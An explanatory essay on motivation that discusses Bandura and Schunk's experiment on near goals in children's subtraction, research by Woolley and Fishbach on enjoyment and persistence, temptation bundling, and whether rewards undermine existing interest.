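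To measure interest, a tester gave each child a stack of subtraction problems and a stack of puzzles about matching symbols to digits, and let them do either, both or neither for 25 minutes. The children who had worked with near goals did more subtraction than any other group, and about as many puzzles as the others. Bandura and Schunk think that satisfaction and a growing sense of ability made the children interested. Children who were more confident about subtraction tended to choose more of it, but the correlation was weak, at 0.27.

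With about ten children in each group, the results are not very precise. The difference in pages finished between the near-goal and distant-goal groups wasn't statistically significant, though the difference in skill was. The experimenter also reminded the near-goal children of the six-page suggestion at the start of the second session. Bandura and Schunk mention no such reminder for the distant-goal group, so the reminder may explain part of the effect. We also can't tell whether the interest lasted, because the tester measured it within days and all the children then finished the lessons with near goals.

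Bandura and Schunk point out that older people given a distant goal often divide it into daily ones on their own. These children couldn't, because they hadn't yet learned division. Near goals are therefore partly a product of planning, since six pages can feel like an achievement only once somebody knows that there are 42 pages and seven sessions.

### Does enjoyment keep people going?

A near goal makes progress satisfying, but the work itself may still be dull. Some people enjoy their workouts and others only want the results, so we can ask which motive keeps people exercising.

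Woolley and Fishbach (2017), in *What Separates Goals We Achieve from Goals We Don't*, describe five studies in which they surveyed 449 people. According to the abstract in National Affairs' *Whatever you want*, people said they pursued long-term goals mainly for the delayed rewards, such as better health. But immediate rewards such as enjoyment, not delayed ones, predicted whether people were keeping their New Year's resolutions and how long they persisted in a single session of studying or exercising.

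A later paper, *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains* (2025), reports a year-long study of American adults. Most of their resolutions were a means to something else, but people were more likely to keep a resolution if they experienced the activity as an end in itself. This predicted success better than how strongly they saw the activity as a means. The researchers found the same among adults in China and when they measured adherence objectively. Woolley and colleagues note that there were good reasons to expect otherwise, since people who think exercise is more important might well keep at it for longer.

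These results are easy to overinterpret. Enjoyment may keep people exercising, but people who keep exercising also get fitter, which may make exercise more enjoyable.

Delayed rewards may also matter a great deal without predicting who persists. Suppose that persistence depends equally on how much someone values health and how much they enjoy exercise, each scored from 0 to 10, and that only people who value health at 8 or more resolve to exercise. Among those people, scores for valuing health span only 2 points, while scores for enjoyment span 10. If the scores are spread evenly and are unrelated to each other, enjoyment will account for about 96% of the variation in persistence. Valuing health will seem to matter little because the people who value it less never made the resolution and so aren't in the comparison.

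Woolley and Fishbach still give delayed rewards an important role. According to *What's the Best Way to Motivate Yourself?*, an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, they think long-term benefits help people set a goal, while enjoying a workout better predicts how long people exercise. So a person can decide to exercise because of the distant result, then choose the kind of exercise by its immediate reward. The school's *Want your New Year's Resolution to stick?* suggests that someone who dreads running could find a running companion or try a Zumba class.

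This advice works best when there are several ways to reach the same result. A person who hates running can dance for exercise instead, but no more enjoyable activity can replace an engine's oil change.

### Rewards in an activity and rewards attached to it

People who love dancing are rewarded by the dancing itself, and a reward of this kind lasts as long as the activity stays enjoyable. Woolley and Fishbach also suggest listening to music while lifting weights, but people could enjoy the same music on the sofa. A reward added to an activity in this way depends on somebody keeping the two together.

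Some people attach rewards to their own tasks. Salamon recommends Andrew Critch's method of eating an M&M whenever you notice yourself really wanting to do something that you want to want to do. One reader tried it for a while but didn't keep it up. Another made a habit of exercising while watching anime or reading for pleasure, and saved favourite foods for after more important work. This reader got more studying done, but thought unpleasant consequences affected their behaviour much more than rewards did.

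*Temptation bundling* means pairing a tempting pleasure with a useful chore. For example, a woman might let herself listen to a gripping audiobook only at the gym. The table gives invented values for what she feels when she decides whether to go.

| | Enjoyment of exercise | Thought of better health | Effort | Audiobook | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 2 | −5 | 0 | −1 |
| With the audiobook | 2 | 2 | −5 | 3 | 2 |
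| Afterwards, if nothing else has changed | 2 | 2 | −5 | 0 | −1 |
| Afterwards, if she has come to enjoy exercise more | 4 | 2 | −5 | 0 | 1 |
| Afterwards, if she has come to enjoy it less | 1 | 2 | −5 | 0 | −2 |

The audiobook gets her to the gym in every case. Whether she keeps going after she finishes it, or after she starts listening at home, depends on how her enjoyment of the gym has changed by then. A study that ended while she was still listening at the gym couldn't show whether she would keep going.

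Paying someone for each drug-free test gives abstinence a prompt reward that competes with the immediate reward of the drug. Once the payments end, something else has to make abstinence attractive, such as better health, a job or the company of people who don't use drugs.

The last row of the table is the most worrying because the added reward has left her worse off than before. Psychologists have long argued about how often this happens. When Bandura and Schunk summarised the evidence in 1981, most studies had involved people who were already very interested in an activity, and the results varied. Rewards given regardless of how well people did tended to reduce their interest, while rewards that showed they had done well tended to sustain it.

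One explanation that fits this pattern is that a reward also carries information. A child who gets a prize for drawing anything at all learns nothing from it about her drawing, and she may come to think of drawing as something one does for prizes. If the prize is for a good drawing, she learns that she can draw. The near goals in the arithmetic experiment would have worked like the second kind of prize, since a child who finished six pages had some evidence that she could subtract.

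The danger is also greatest for people who already like what they are doing. If someone's enjoyment of exercise is 4 and her other values match the first row of the table, the total is 1 and she goes to the gym without extra reward. If being paid reduced her enjoyment to 2, she would stop going when the payments ended. The children who were bad at subtraction had little interest to lose. Bandura and Schunk complained that the dispute over existing interest had led researchers to neglect how people become interested in things they don't yet like.

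An attached reward could help even with the oil change. A driver might choose a garage next to a favourite bakery and then find it easy to go. But an urge for cinnamon buns will lead the driver to the garage only if they have already remembered that the oil needs changing.
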